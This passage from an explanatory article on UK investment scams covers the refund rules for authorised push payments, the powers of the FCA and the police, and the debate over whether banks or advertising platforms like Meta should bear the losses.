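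Banks can ask questions, show a warning or refuse a payment. Since October 2024 they have also been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours beyond the usual deadline, the end of the next working day, if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone is deceiving the customer. Unlike an on-screen warning, a delay gives the victim time to talk to somebody else, though it may not be enough if the fake adviser has already coached them.

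### Which losses banks must refund

The rules on authorised push payments require the sending bank to refund the victim and the receiving bank to pay half the cost. This gives the receiving bank a reason to look for criminals among its own customers. The sending bank normally refunds the victim within five working days, though it can take longer to investigate. It may deduct up to £100, unless the victim's vulnerability contributed to the loss.

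A bank can refuse reimbursement if the customer was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a clear and specific warning without good reason. The bank has to prove gross negligence, which means more than ordinary carelessness. It can't use this exception against a customer whose vulnerability made it harder for them to protect themselves.

| How the money reached the scammer | Do the rules require a refund? |
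|---|---|
| Transfer to someone else's UK account | Yes, up to £85,000 |
| Transfer to the victim's own exchange account, then cryptocurrency to the scammer | No |
| Transfer to an account abroad | No |
| Card payment | No, but the card provider may be able to reverse it |

The £85,000 cap applies to the whole claim, so someone who sent £120,000 to a fake broker in several payments could lose at least £35,000. However, the average investment scam loss is far below the cap, so the low refund rate is probably due more to the use of cryptocurrency and foreign accounts than to the cap.

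The 13-month limit may also matter more for investment scams than for most others, because it runs from the last payment and a victim who believes the money is growing has no reason to claim. Someone who falls outside the rules can still complain to the bank and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which may decide that the bank should have spotted the fraud.

### What the FCA and the police can do

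The FCA can warn the public, prosecute people who promote investments unlawfully and ask platforms or website hosts to remove material. It can't fine Meta over paid scam adverts, because Ofcom regulates the platforms. Many of the advertisers are also outside Britain, where the FCA has much less power. According to Reuters, the National Crime Agency has taken down some scam networks in countries such as Nigeria that targeted Britons on social media.

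Authorities can more easily act against people who promote investments under their own names. In June 2025 the FCA and regulators in several other countries acted together against unlawful financial influencers. The FCA announced three arrests and 50 warnings, which it expected to lead to more than 650 removal requests to social media platforms. The number of arrests is a poor guide to the risk of being caught for a call centre that uses somebody else's face, because it lacks the known face, address and reputation that an influencer in Britain has.

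Removing a website protects later visitors but doesn't recover money already lost. Action against the people, bank accounts or companies behind several sites should have a longer-lasting effect, since those are harder to replace than a website.

Under its 2026 Fraud Strategy, the government plans to spend £250 million over three years, or about £83 million a year, on tackling all kinds of fraud. Reported losses to investment fraud alone came to almost £880 million in 2025. Ministers and the advertising industry are also working to make it clearer who buys and sells adverts, and are expected to report in early 2027, according to Business Quarter.

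### Who should pay for the losses

Banks argue they pay for frauds that begin on other companies' services. UK Finance found that 96% of investment scams start online, a figure Ofcom repeats in its consultation. Revolut told Reuters that Meta's platforms were the largest source of authorised fraud reported to it. Under the UK's refund rules, the sending and receiving banks share the cost of refunding victims, and the platform that sold the advert keeps its fee and contributes nothing.

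UK Finance counts email, dating apps and ordinary websites as online, so the 96% doesn't show how many victims first saw a paid advert. Ofcom estimates that between 181,000 and 202,000 people in the UK lose money each year after engaging with a fraudulent advert, but that includes fake shops and other scams as well as investments.

Meta says it fights scams aggressively and that financial advertisers are responsible for obeying the law. It has exchanged information about scams with some UK banks since 2024, in line with its view that the industries should tackle fraud together. There is a reasonable case for leaving some of the cost with banks. A platform may show an advert once, while a bank may process several payments over the following months and has the last chance to stop each one. If banks could pass on the whole cost, they would have less reason to check payments carefully.

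But the same reasoning applies to platforms. Martin Lewis told Reuters that the problem of scam adverts is financial rather than technological, and that platforms will spend enough on stopping them only when it is in their financial interest. The difference between Meta's British and Australian checks supports his view, though that test involved only two adverts. Ofcom estimates that connecting a platform's systems to the FCA's register would have a set-up cost of about £22,800 to £45,600. That is trivial for a company of Meta's size, but it excludes the much harder task of finding financial adverts that advertisers haven't declared as such.

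European Union negotiators agreed on a compromise in November 2025 that would still have banks refund victims first, but would let them recover the money from a platform that knew about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it. A similar UK rule could cover the advertisers that the FCA had already reported to Meta. It wouldn't help with a new advert that nobody had reported, and a bank would still have to show which advert led to the loss. Victims often can't find the advert by the time they realise what has happened. Ofcom's proposal for searchable advert libraries could make these adverts easier to trace.
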